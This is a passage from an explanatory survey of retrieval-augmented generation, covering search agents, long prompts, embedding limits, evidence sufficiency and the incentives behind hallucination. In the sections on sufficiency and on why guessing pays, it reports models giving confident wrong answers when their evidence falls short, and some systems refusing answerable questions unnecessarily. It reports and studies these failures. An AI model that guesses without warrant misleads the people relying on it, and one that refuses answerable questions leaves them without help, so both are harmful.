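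The 2020 training adjusted the encoder that turns a question into numbers. Here the retriever stays fixed and the training changes the queries, which people can read. But both methods reward only the result, so a lucky guess after a useless search scores the same as a well-researched answer. According to *Search-R2* (2026), agents trained this way often make redundant or badly timed searches. *DeepDive* (2025) penalizes similar queries, and *LOTAPO* (2026) estimates how much each round of searching contributed to the result. Searching step by step is also slow, so *ParallelSearch* (2025) trains models to split a question into parts and search for them at the same time. That would not help with the perfume question, because the agent can't look up the singer's birthplace until it has her name.

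Systems that write long reports often divide the work among several agents. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes one from the Chinese company Meituan. Several planning agents search briefly and propose outlines, which other agents merge and criticise. Research agents then work in parallel, and each searches for sources and writes one section with citations. Editing agents then fix repetition and contradictions using facts already in the draft. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a similar division, with a lead agent, parallel search agents and an agent for citations. Because a report has no single right answer, developers can train such systems with rubrics, which list the criteria a good report should meet.

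Search agents pass the reading test, since their entries are web pages or documents. They also pass the editing test in a limited sense, because an operator can block a page without retraining the model but can't rewrite the web. Whether they pass the reporting test depends on what the operator records. Meituan's finished sections do not preserve every page its agents read. In systems where one agent writes from another's summary, the writing agent may never have received the source.

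### Whole documents in a long prompt

Four other methods also add information to a model, but they do less well on the three tests:

| Method | Reading | Editing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents in a long prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the report lists every document |
| Fine-tuning on new text | No | No | No |
| Memory tables learned in training | No | No | Only as row numbers |
| Passages compressed into vectors | No | Yes | Yes, if the store links vectors to their sources |

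Long prompts are the closest to retrieval. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepts up to 1.05 million tokens, so a developer with a small document collection can put all of it in the prompt instead of searching it. The system can then report what it gave the model, but this doesn't help a reader find the passage behind an answer.

Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, compared the two approaches on 162 questions about the safe use of three factory machines. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered every question with retrieved passages and with all three manuals in the prompt. GPT-5 Pro then compared the answers with reference answers validated by experts. The results, averaged over the two models, were:

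| Method | Correct | Input tokens per question | Cost per question | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manuals in the prompt | 73.1% | 247,754 | $0.118 | 4.7 seconds |
| Embedding search | 65.4% | 8,399 | $0.0045 | 5.4 seconds |
| Keyword search | 60.8% | 8,569 | $0.0046 | 5.1 seconds |

The long prompt cost 26 times as much as embedding search, or about $1.50 for each additional correct answer. The differences in time were not statistically significant. In the 324 pairs of answers, only the long prompt was right 52 times, and only embedding search was right 27 times. The cost figures appear to be based on the full price for every token, but the manuals were the same each time and providers commonly discount repeated text, so the real gap could be smaller. The judge also marked some answers wrong for correctly stating that the manuals didn't settle the question.

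A long prompt is therefore the better choice when the collection fits in it and a wrong answer costs much more than the extra tokens. It also suits questions whose answers are spread over many sections. Retrieval is better when people ask many questions on a tight budget, and it is the only one of the two that works when the collection is too large for the prompt. Hamilton and colleagues suggest using retrieval by default and the long prompt for difficult questions.

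The results of other comparisons depend on how well the developers have built each system. In *LongR* (2026), a model trained to reason over long prompts beat both a single lookup and a search agent on LongBench v2, a test with long documents. The paper's explanation is that passages similar to the question can omit the context that connects them. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) kept some of that context by putting the retrieved passages back in their original order. This consistently matched or beat two more complicated retrieval systems given the same number of tokens.

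### Fine-tuning, memory tables and vectors

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, in this case on new documents. It fails all three tests because the new facts end up in the same weights as everything else, with no separate entries to read, delete or report.

Izacard and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-11B, without retrieval, on the 2020 answers to their 248 training questions. It answered only 3.6% of the 2020 test questions correctly, whereas Atlas, with the same training and a 2020 index, answered 60.5% correctly. So training T5 on some of the new answers did not teach it the rest. But the researchers did not fine-tune T5 on articles containing the missing answers, which would have been a fairer test of fine-tuning as a way to add knowledge.

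Memory tables add room for facts with little extra computation, because the model looks up only a few of their weights at a time. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, trained tables with up to 128 billion weights and found especially large gains on factual tasks. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) presents Engram, which uses short sequences of tokens, such as names, to look up rows of numbers and add them to the network's internal state. A gate reduces the effect of rows that don't fit the context. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent Chinese model, has two Engram layers, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026).

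A program could record which rows Engram looked up, but a reader couldn't interpret the numbers in them. Changing a row by hand is also risky because unrelated phrases can share a row, as *TF-Engram* (2026) points out. That paper's version keeps its table on a separate disk and builds it without training, which should make editing easier. But its entries are still unreadable, so storing a table outside the model is not enough to make it external memory.

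A store can also contain vectors made from particular texts. These are lists of numbers, like those in an index. One early design, kNN-LM, stores a vector for every token in a collection and uses the closest matches to adjust the model's next-token probabilities. Other designs compress a whole passage into a few vectors, which take up less of the model's input than the text would. The model never receives the text, so reading the original doesn't show which details survived the compression. The vectors must also suit a particular model's internal representations, so an operator who changes models may have to rebuild the store, whereas plain text works with any model.

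## Relevance: whether the right passage is found

Even a well-built store helps only if the retriever finds the passage that a question needs. A passage is relevant if it contains information that helps answer the question, and shared wording or a shared topic is an unreliable sign of this. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) gives the example of a question about how bacteria evade ciprofloxacin. A passage about fluoroquinolone resistance in *E. coli* is highly relevant because ciprofloxacin is a fluoroquinolone, but it shares hardly any words with the question. A passage about the side effects of ciprofloxacin names the drug but doesn't help answer the question.

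Retrievers can only estimate relevance from similarity, so both BM25 and an embedding retriever can rank the side effects first. To measure how often this happens, researchers have people mark the relevant documents for each test question. In most of the studies below, recall is the share of these documents that the retriever returns. This is stricter than the measure used for the PopQA results, which required only one passage containing the answer.

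### What a missed passage costs

The effect of retrieval on answers depends on three quantities:

accuracy = R·a + (1 − R)·m

R is the chance that the retriever returns the needed passage, a is the model's accuracy when it does, and m is its accuracy when it doesn't. If R = 0.8, a = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the model's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

Raising R to 0.95 brings the total to 0.865, while raising a to 0.95 brings it only to 0.80, mainly because retrieval has more room to improve in this example. Increasing a by one point raises the total slightly more than increasing R by one point. But a perfect retriever would raise the total to 0.90, while a model that never misread a passage would raise it to 0.84.

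Each additional question for which the retriever finds the passage adds a − m correct answers on average, so retrieval matters less when the model already knows the answers. With m = 0.7, the same improvement in R would add only 3 points. The calculation also assumes that a and m stay the same as R changes, but they may not. The extra passages a better retriever finds may belong to harder questions, and misleading passages on the right topic can push m below the model's closed-book accuracy.

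### The limits of one vector per document

Most embedding retrievers store a single vector (a list of numbers) for each document. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that this limits which combinations of documents a search can return.

The simplest embedding is a single number. Suppose three documents have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The retriever multiplies each by the query's number, so the top two are documents 3 and 2 for any positive query, and documents 1 and 2 for any negative one. No query returns documents 1 and 3 as the top two. Other numbers don't help, because the highest and the lowest can never both score above the one in between. Adding a second number to each embedding makes every pair retrievable for three documents, but the count of possible pairs grows quickly with the size of the collection.

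For the general case, Weller and colleagues give every vector a length of 1 and require each wanted document to outscore every unwanted one by at least 2γ. If a store has n documents and any k of them might be the right top k, the number of entries in each vector, d, must satisfy

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n. Every combination needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores forces these query vectors to lie at least 2γ apart. Only so many points can lie that far apart on a sphere in d dimensions.

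With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard for current models, returning any 2 of a million documents takes at least 12 numbers. Returning any 100 takes at least 425, and any 1,000 at least 3,296, more than most web-scale systems use. So the theorem is a serious obstacle to returning a long and complete list, but not to finding two or three passages. Without the gap, about two numbers per document returned are enough for a collection of any size, but only if the computer stores them with unlimited precision.

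These figures are minimums. To test what is achievable in practice, Weller and colleagues used an optimiser to adjust the query and document vectors directly, without any text, so that every pair of documents would be the top two results for some query. With 4 numbers per vector, the optimiser failed at 10 documents, and with 45 it failed at 626. They extrapolate that vectors of 1,024 numbers would fail at about 4 million documents, but this is weak evidence because the curve was fitted to vectors of at most 45 numbers.

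### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues then built a test called LIMIT out of very simple text. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Exactly two documents answer each query. These answers all come from the same 46 documents, which form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 documents.

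| Retriever | Recall in the top 100 of 50,000 | Recall in the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Promptriever, the best single-vector model | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors per document | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The theorem can't explain these failures. In the optimiser experiment, vectors of 12 numbers were enough for all pairs of 46 documents, and the embedding models in the table use thousands. The models seem not to learn suitable vectors from text. When Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar examples, its top-10 recall on the full version rose from near zero to at most 2.8%.

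In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in more realistic data. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the list of right documents to calculate the best query vector they could for each test question. These vectors achieved at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets, while real query encoders, which have only the text of the question, rarely exceeded 50%. This shows that the document vectors rarely limit retrieval, although the calculation can't be used for real searches because it needs the right documents in advance. They also constructed an artificial task that a small query encoder can perform perfectly, but that a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to learn.

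### Ways round the limit

BM25 does well on LIMIT because each query names the item exactly as the documents do. It works like an embedding with a separate entry for every word in the vocabulary, so it has far more dimensions than a neural model. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version of LIMIT fell by more than 89%, and Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 39%. BM25 then scored lower than most of the single-vector models.

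Multi-vector models such as ColBERT keep one vector for each token. To score a document, the system takes each of the query's vectors, finds the document vector that matches it best and averages these best scores:

S = (1/L) Σ_q max_p ( **q** · **p** )

Here **q** runs over the query's L vectors and **p** over the document's. In a search for a red waterproof jacket, "red" and "waterproof" can then match different parts of a product description instead of sharing one vector. Storing more vectors makes the index larger. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, Wikum and colleagues' multi-vector model had 99.8% recall on new queries. A single-vector model learned the training queries perfectly but had 6.8% recall on new ones.

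Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that the advantage of multi-vector models can be fundamental. They study queries that combine several conditions, each of which can be met in several ways, such as a jacket that is red or orange and also waterproof or water-resistant. For one family of such tasks, the size of a single vector has to grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while a multi-vector representation grows only polynomially. On ANDOR, a shopping test they based on this idea, multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector models, and about twice as high after fine-tuning. They regard LIMIT as easier because other researchers had closed much of its gap by fine-tuning, but that is hard to reconcile with the 6.8% that Wikum and colleagues found. A retriever can also produce several vectors for the query alone.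 *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) tested this method on artificial data, where it found every target, while models with one query vector never got above 20%.

A reranker, by contrast, reads the question and the candidate documents together. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered all 1,000 queries in the small version of LIMIT when given them in one prompt with all 46 documents. When the store is large, a retriever that uses less compute first draws up a shortlist. The reranker only reorders that shortlist, so it can't recover a document that the retriever left out.

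### When an agent can search again

A search agent can also try a new query when the results are poor. How much the retriever then matters is hard to test on the live web, because the pages and the search engine keep changing. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a fixed store of 100,195 web documents. Its 830 questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of facts that are hard to find on the web. An OpenAI model proposed evidence for each question, and 14 student annotators spent over 400 hours checking it and filling gaps. The other documents are distractors from Google searches on parts of the questions. Because the store contains the evidence for every question, a failure must come from the retriever or the agent.

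Chen and colleagues gave each agent the first 512 tokens of the top five documents per search. The embedding retriever, Qwen3-Embed-8B, raised the accuracy of every agent:

| Agent's model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embed-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning effort | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

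Repeated searching made an even bigger difference than the choice of retriever. With the whole question as the query, BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents. GPT-5, which wrote its own queries and searched about 23 times per question, found 61.7% of them with the same retriever. So with an agent, R depends on the model that writes the queries as well as on the retriever.

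These results also allow a rough check of the accuracy formula. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly, which estimates a. With the embedding retriever, its searches found 36.9% of the evidence. If R is 0.369 and m is zero, the formula predicts a score of 34.5%, and the actual score was 35.4%. For BM25, it predicts 15.4%, and the actual score was 14.6%. The close match is partly luck, because the average share of evidence found differs from the share of questions with all their evidence found. Still, GPT-4.1's failures clearly came from not finding the documents rather than from an inability to understand them.

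Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, argue that the test had been unfair to BM25. Its default settings for repeated words and document length suit short passages, but these documents average about 5,200 words. On a sample of 100 questions, better settings raised the accuracy of an agent using GPT-5.4 from 64% to 82%. (Hsu and colleagues chose the settings with the help of 100 of the test's own questions, which may flatter the result a little.)

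Hsu and colleagues' agent could also look further down the rankings and open whole documents. With BM25 and these tools, GPT-5 scored 74.6%. Chen and colleagues' original GPT-5 agent, graded by the same judge, scored 73.0% with the embedding retriever and 58.3% with BM25. A newer model, GPT-5.5, reached 83.1% with BM25. Hsu and colleagues have shown that BM25 can be good enough for this test, but they haven't shown that it is as good as embeddings, because they didn't give an embedding retriever the same tools.

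In their logs, some documents also appeared in the search results without reaching the model. Each search returned up to 1,000 documents but displayed only the top five until the agent requested more. GPT-5.5's searches returned 94.7% of the evidence documents, but the model received excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. Lengthening the ranked list beyond 50 documents continued to raise the share returned but not the share received. R in the formula should therefore count only passages that the model receives.

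An agent can also waste its extra searches. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8% in the same set-up, and Hsu and colleagues attribute part of the gap between it and GPT-5.5 to how it handled wrong guesses. They give the example of a search for a cosy ramen shop near Tokyo Station with a red lantern outside. Both models might start with a well-known chain such as Ichiran, but GPT-5.5 would return to the original clues when that guess didn't fit, whereas Opus 4.7 would keep searching for Ichiran.

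BrowseComp-Plus is small compared with the web. When Chen and colleagues enlarged its collection to 9.8 million documents, the share of the evidence in the embedding retriever's top five results fell from 14.5% to 11.6%, and one weak agent's accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. BM25 improved slightly, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is, but it still did worse than the embedding retriever. *CORE* (2026) uses a newer version of the benchmark that pairs the questions with a separately built web collection of 400 billion tokens.

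### Evidence that shares little wording with the question

Some questions need reasoning even to recognise the relevant text. A programmer's question may need the documentation for a function the question doesn't name, and a mathematical problem may need a theorem the person asking has never heard of. *BRIGHT* (2024) was the first major test of retrieval for such questions. According to *QReason* (2026), *BRIGHT* has 1,384 questions from fields such as economics, psychology and coding. The best retriever in 2024 scored 24.3 out of 100 on a measure that rewards placing relevant passages near the top of the first ten results. Adding a language model's reasoning to the query helped, but the best score stayed below 30.

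*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) improved on this test with BRIGHT-PRO. For each of 739 questions from the StackExchange forums, experts listed the separate points a good answer needs, nearly four on average, and collected passages for each point. The score gives less credit for several passages on the same point. BGE-Reasoner-8B, an embedding model trained for such questions, scored 68.0, compared with 45.8 for OpenAI's general-purpose text-embedding-3-large and 40.3 for BM25. Training mattered more than size, since a model with 4 billion weights that the researchers had trained to find complementary passages beat general-purpose models with 7 or 8 billion.

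Most of BM25's disadvantage disappeared when an agent wrote the queries. On a sample of 175 questions, Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5-mini search until it judged the evidence sufficient, and GPT-5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5. With BGE-Reasoner-8B, the agent's answers averaged 4.43 after 5.1 searches, and with BM25 they averaged 4.42 after 5.7. BM25 works best when the query contains the same terms as the evidence, and the agent can guess the technical terms the evidence is likely to contain and search for those.

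Searching repeatedly doesn't always find the right passage. In one run, on a question about a plugin for the robot simulator Gazebo, the agent searched thirteen times without finding either of the relevant documents, then wrongly concluded that the plugin was obsolete. In another, the agent made seven searches, all on the same half of a two-part question about climate data.

### Better retrieval without better answers

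Better retrieval scores may not lead to better answers even without an agent. Bal and Puhan compared five ways of retrieving ten passages from a collection of about 40,000 for each of 250 biomedical questions. They kept everything else the same, and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers. The baseline was a plain embedding search. A hybrid method merged that search's ranking with BM25's, and a third used a reranker to choose the best ten of 30 candidates. The fourth searched with three rewordings of the question, and the fifth favoured passages that differed from each other.

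In the results below, precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, recall measures whether those passages contain the information needed, and the answer score measures how directly the answer addresses the question. All three run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.809 | 0.887 | 0.695 |
| Hybrid with BM25 | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.696 |
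| Reranking | 0.852 | 0.852 | 0.701 |
| Three rewordings | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.680 |
| Varied passages | 0.824 | 0.775 | 0.658 |
| No retrieval | – | – | 0.287 |

Retrieval of any kind helped greatly, but the choice of method made little difference. Reranking raised precision by 4.3 points but the answer score by only 0.6, far less than the margin of error of about 3 points. This may be because R in the accuracy formula depends on whether the needed passage is among the ten, and reranking mostly removed irrelevant passages while also losing some needed ones. Irrelevant passages apparently did little harm to GPT-4o-mini's answers, since searching for three rewordings reduced precision by 14 points but the answer score by only 1.5. The method with the lowest recall also had the lowest answer score.

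However, the answer score does not measure whether an answer is correct, and GPT-4o-mini also did the grading. Pajaziti (2026), in *Building a Reliable Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) System with Hallucination Awareness*, measured correctness using questions on about 60 research papers. There too, better retrieval scores did not always improve the answers proportionally. Some of the remaining errors were unnecessary refusals, in which the system replied that it had too little evidence to answer.

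## Sufficiency: whether the passages settle the question

A passage can be relevant without settling the question. Suppose someone asks which country Ali lives in, and the retriever returns "Ali lives in Paris." There is a Paris in France and another in Texas, so the passage doesn't establish the country. If the retriever also returns a passage about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, the answer is almost certainly France.

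*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient context for a question if the information in them makes some answer plausible. A plausible answer is one that could answer the question, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. Taken literally, this definition would make "Ali lives in Paris" sufficient for a question about Ali's birthplace, since France is a plausible answer. But the paper also gives a stricter version, which requires the passages to contain everything needed for a definitive answer. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages are insufficient.

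Passages can settle a question even if answering it takes some reasoning, as long as they supply every fact the reasoning needs. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't settle where Bob was born, but adding a passage that names his mother as Alice and another stating that all of Alice's children were born in New York would.

The definition does not require the answer to be true, so passages can be sufficient and wrong, and a system can judge sufficiency without already knowing the right answer. To test how well a model can do this, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions and their passages by hand. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels, while checking whether the passages contained the right answer matched 81%.

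The researchers then had Gemini label larger sets of questions. The passages were sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, which comes with hand-picked web pages. In Musique, whose questions require two to four linked facts, they were sufficient for only 44.6%.

### What models do when the passages fall short

Ideally, a model would answer when it can do so correctly and abstain otherwise. Five models from 2024 fell well short of this on the 115 hand-labelled questions, of which 63 had sufficient passages and 52 did not.

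| Model | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |

The models did respond to the quality of the passages. They abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient passages and on at most 11% of the others. But when the passages fell short, they still gave a wrong answer 15–40% of the time. (With only 52 questions, a single answer changes these figures by about 2 points.)

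Adding passages also made models less likely to abstain. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer every question without passages but only 18.6% with them, apparently on FreshQA. Much of that drop is desirable, because most of FreshQA's passages did settle the question. Joren and colleagues suspect that passages make a model more confident even when they are insufficient.

On the larger sets, the stronger models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the model supplied a missing fact from memory. For example, one question asked which role an actress from a certain film had played in the series *Married... with Children*, and the passages named the film's actresses but not their television roles. A system that refused whenever its passages were insufficient would lose all these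 correct answers, but it would also avoid giving readers answers they can't check against a passage.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace wrong guesses to the way developers train and test models. Their account of initial training starts from the task of telling valid statements from errors. Any language model can attempt this task by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. They prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least twice its error rate on this task, apart from correction terms that are often small.

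Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't classify a birthday correctly if it never appeared in the training text. In a simplified setting, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is an approximate lower limit on the hallucination rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes the model's probabilities roughly match the training data, and later training can change that.

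Later training could teach the model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage that. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when

p > k / (1 + k)

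| Penalty k | Answer only if p exceeds | Expected score from answering if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular tests score a wrong answer the same as an abstention (k = 0), so a guess with any chance of being right beats abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Developers who choose models and training methods by accuracy will therefore tend to favour guessing.

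Search can change p but not the threshold. A decisive passage might raise p from 0.2 to 0.95, which justifies answering at every penalty in the table. If the search finds nothing decisive, as it must when nobody has published the birthday, p stays near 0.2. With k = 0, a guess then still earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, extends the analysis to models that search. Under Jin and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward for search agents, for example, an agent whose searches had failed could gain nothing by admitting it.

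The threshold is also why sufficiency alone can't determine when a model should answer. If a passage says a person "lives in Paris" and there is a 97% chance that the person lives in France, a model should answer "France" when k = 3, even though the passage is insufficient by Joren and colleagues' standard. The model should abstain when the penalty for a wrong answer is 99 times the reward for a right one, because the threshold is then 99%.

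### Telling models the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. They tried this with four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The first two columns show accuracy when the question doesn't mention scoring, and the other three show the average score with a penalty of 1.

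| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. Stating the penalty improved every model's score, and the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better by never answering.

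Developers can also build the incentive into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards models for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Joren and colleagues had poor results when they trained a model on examples of abstention. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 2,000 questions, replacing the answers to 400 that had insufficient passages with "I don't know". On Musique, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning without these replacements eliminated abstention, so the "I don't know" examples helped a little, but not enough to offset the effect of training on so many confident answers.

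### Objections to the incentive argument

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that better incentives can't fix hallucination because a language model only continues patterns in text and has no internal representation of what it knows. They say the model can't withhold an answer, since it must always produce a next token, and that it can't learn when to abstain just by being rewarded for it. They conclude that only an external component can prevent false answers, and cite their own "Licensing Oracle", which checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails.

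The point about next tokens is weak, because "I don't know" is also made of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that models can learn to write it, but regard it as one more text pattern. Even so, the pattern carries useful information. The models Joren and colleagues tested abstained far more often when the passages were insufficient, and those Kalai and colleagues tested did so when the penalty was higher. The negative scores at high penalties fit a milder version of the objection, that models have some information about their own reliability but overestimate it. An external check also has limits, since it can confirm only what its database covers.

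*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that some hallucination is unavoidable and that scoring that rewards guessing adds to it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. These positions are closer than they look, since a model that always abstained would never hallucinate but would be useless. The practical question is how many correct answers a developer must give up to remove a given number of wrong ones.

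The evidence for the incentive argument is also incomplete. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a safeguard, but not that such scores caused the guessing in today's models. Claude Haiku 4.5's frequent refusals on SimpleQA Verified show that developers don't all respond to these scores in the same way. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how serious an error would be. Their three-way scoring also leaves out hedged answers, such as "probably France, unless you mean Paris, Texas", which may often be the most useful reply.

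A system can use external signals as one input when deciding whether to answer. Joren and colleagues combined a model's estimate of its own confidence with a second model's judgement of whether the passages were sufficient, and had the system abstain when the combined score fell below a threshold the operator could set. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the HotPotQA questions, its accuracy on those questions was more than 5 points higher with this method than with confidence alone. The sufficiency judgement added nothing for Gemma 27B on Musique, where the model was usually wrong anyway.

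### Questions that have no answer

Some questions lack a sufficient passage because they have no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, with and without a search of Wikipedia, on 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable, and these were paired with similar questions that had answers. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about unknown facts, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

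Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. (The paper gives the first figure as 54.7%, which doesn't match its results for the individual models.) On the unanswerable questions, the share of correct abstentions fell from 53.6% to 47.7%. More than half of this fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. For most models, then, the harm from search was small. The more serious problem is that they failed to abstain on about half of the unanswerable questions, with or without search.

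Models did worst on questions that left something out, abstaining or asking for clarification on only 22.0% of them with search. When Xie and colleagues raised the limit on o4-mini's searches from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven, while its abstention on unanswerable questions kept getting worse. Negative evidence, meaning retrieved text that itself indicates that the question has no answer, helped models abstain. Such text is probably scarce for many questions, because people seldom write about what nobody knows.

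False premises are particularly risky for retrieval, since a search can return accurate passages that seem to fit the question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The system searches trusted sites and then the wider web, filters the results and checks each claim in its answer against them. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, it found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed that as his second, although it was his first. Checking claims against passages can easily miss such an error, because the passages do support the claim that he won in 2022.

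Haque and colleagues call this "false-premise overclaiming". On 65 of their 650 questions, a judge model preferred the answer a Llama model gave without search to the one the same model gave with it. Overclaiming contributed to about 14 of those 65 cases. That count leaves out questions on which both versions accepted the false premise, so it isn't an error rate. The study also provides little evidence about larger models. The researchers suggest checking whether a question is answerable before searching. This would catch the question about the tiger's eggs, but other false premises can be found only by looking up the facts.

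### Distracting passages and their position

Even when one passage settles the question, others can mislead the model. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. The hardest 111, called Seal-0, include only questions that GPT-4.1 and several other models had failed in 10 to 15 attempts, so those models score close to zero by design.

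GPT-5, which Pham and colleagues tested later, scored 43.2% on Seal-0 with search and 15.3% without. On all 254 questions, it scored 63.8% with search and 37.8% without. The questions were already public by then, so some may have appeared in its training data or search results. Five researchers with access to Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and the best of them scored 64%.

Search made some models less accurate. When Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the 254 questions fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. Its accuracy fell by 20.8 points on questions about facts from before 2024 and rose by 5.4 points on those about 2025. The results apparently displaced many correct answers the model had memorized and supplied few new facts. GPT-4.1, using ChatGPT's own search, gained 6.9 points on questions with conflicting results but only 3.7 on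 those with unhelpful ones, as one would expect, because conflicting results at least include the right answer. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. On Seal-0, o3 scored 11.7% at low effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high.

To separate distraction from difficulty, Pham and colleagues gave models only the document that contained or implied the answer. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0%, compared with 20.5% when it did its own searching. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.2%, compared with 15.4% with search results in this experiment. Better evidence more than doubled both scores, but the models still failed about half the questions.

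In another version of the test, the researchers hid the right document among 12, 20 or 30 others that looked relevant but didn't help. With the right document in first place, accuracy was:

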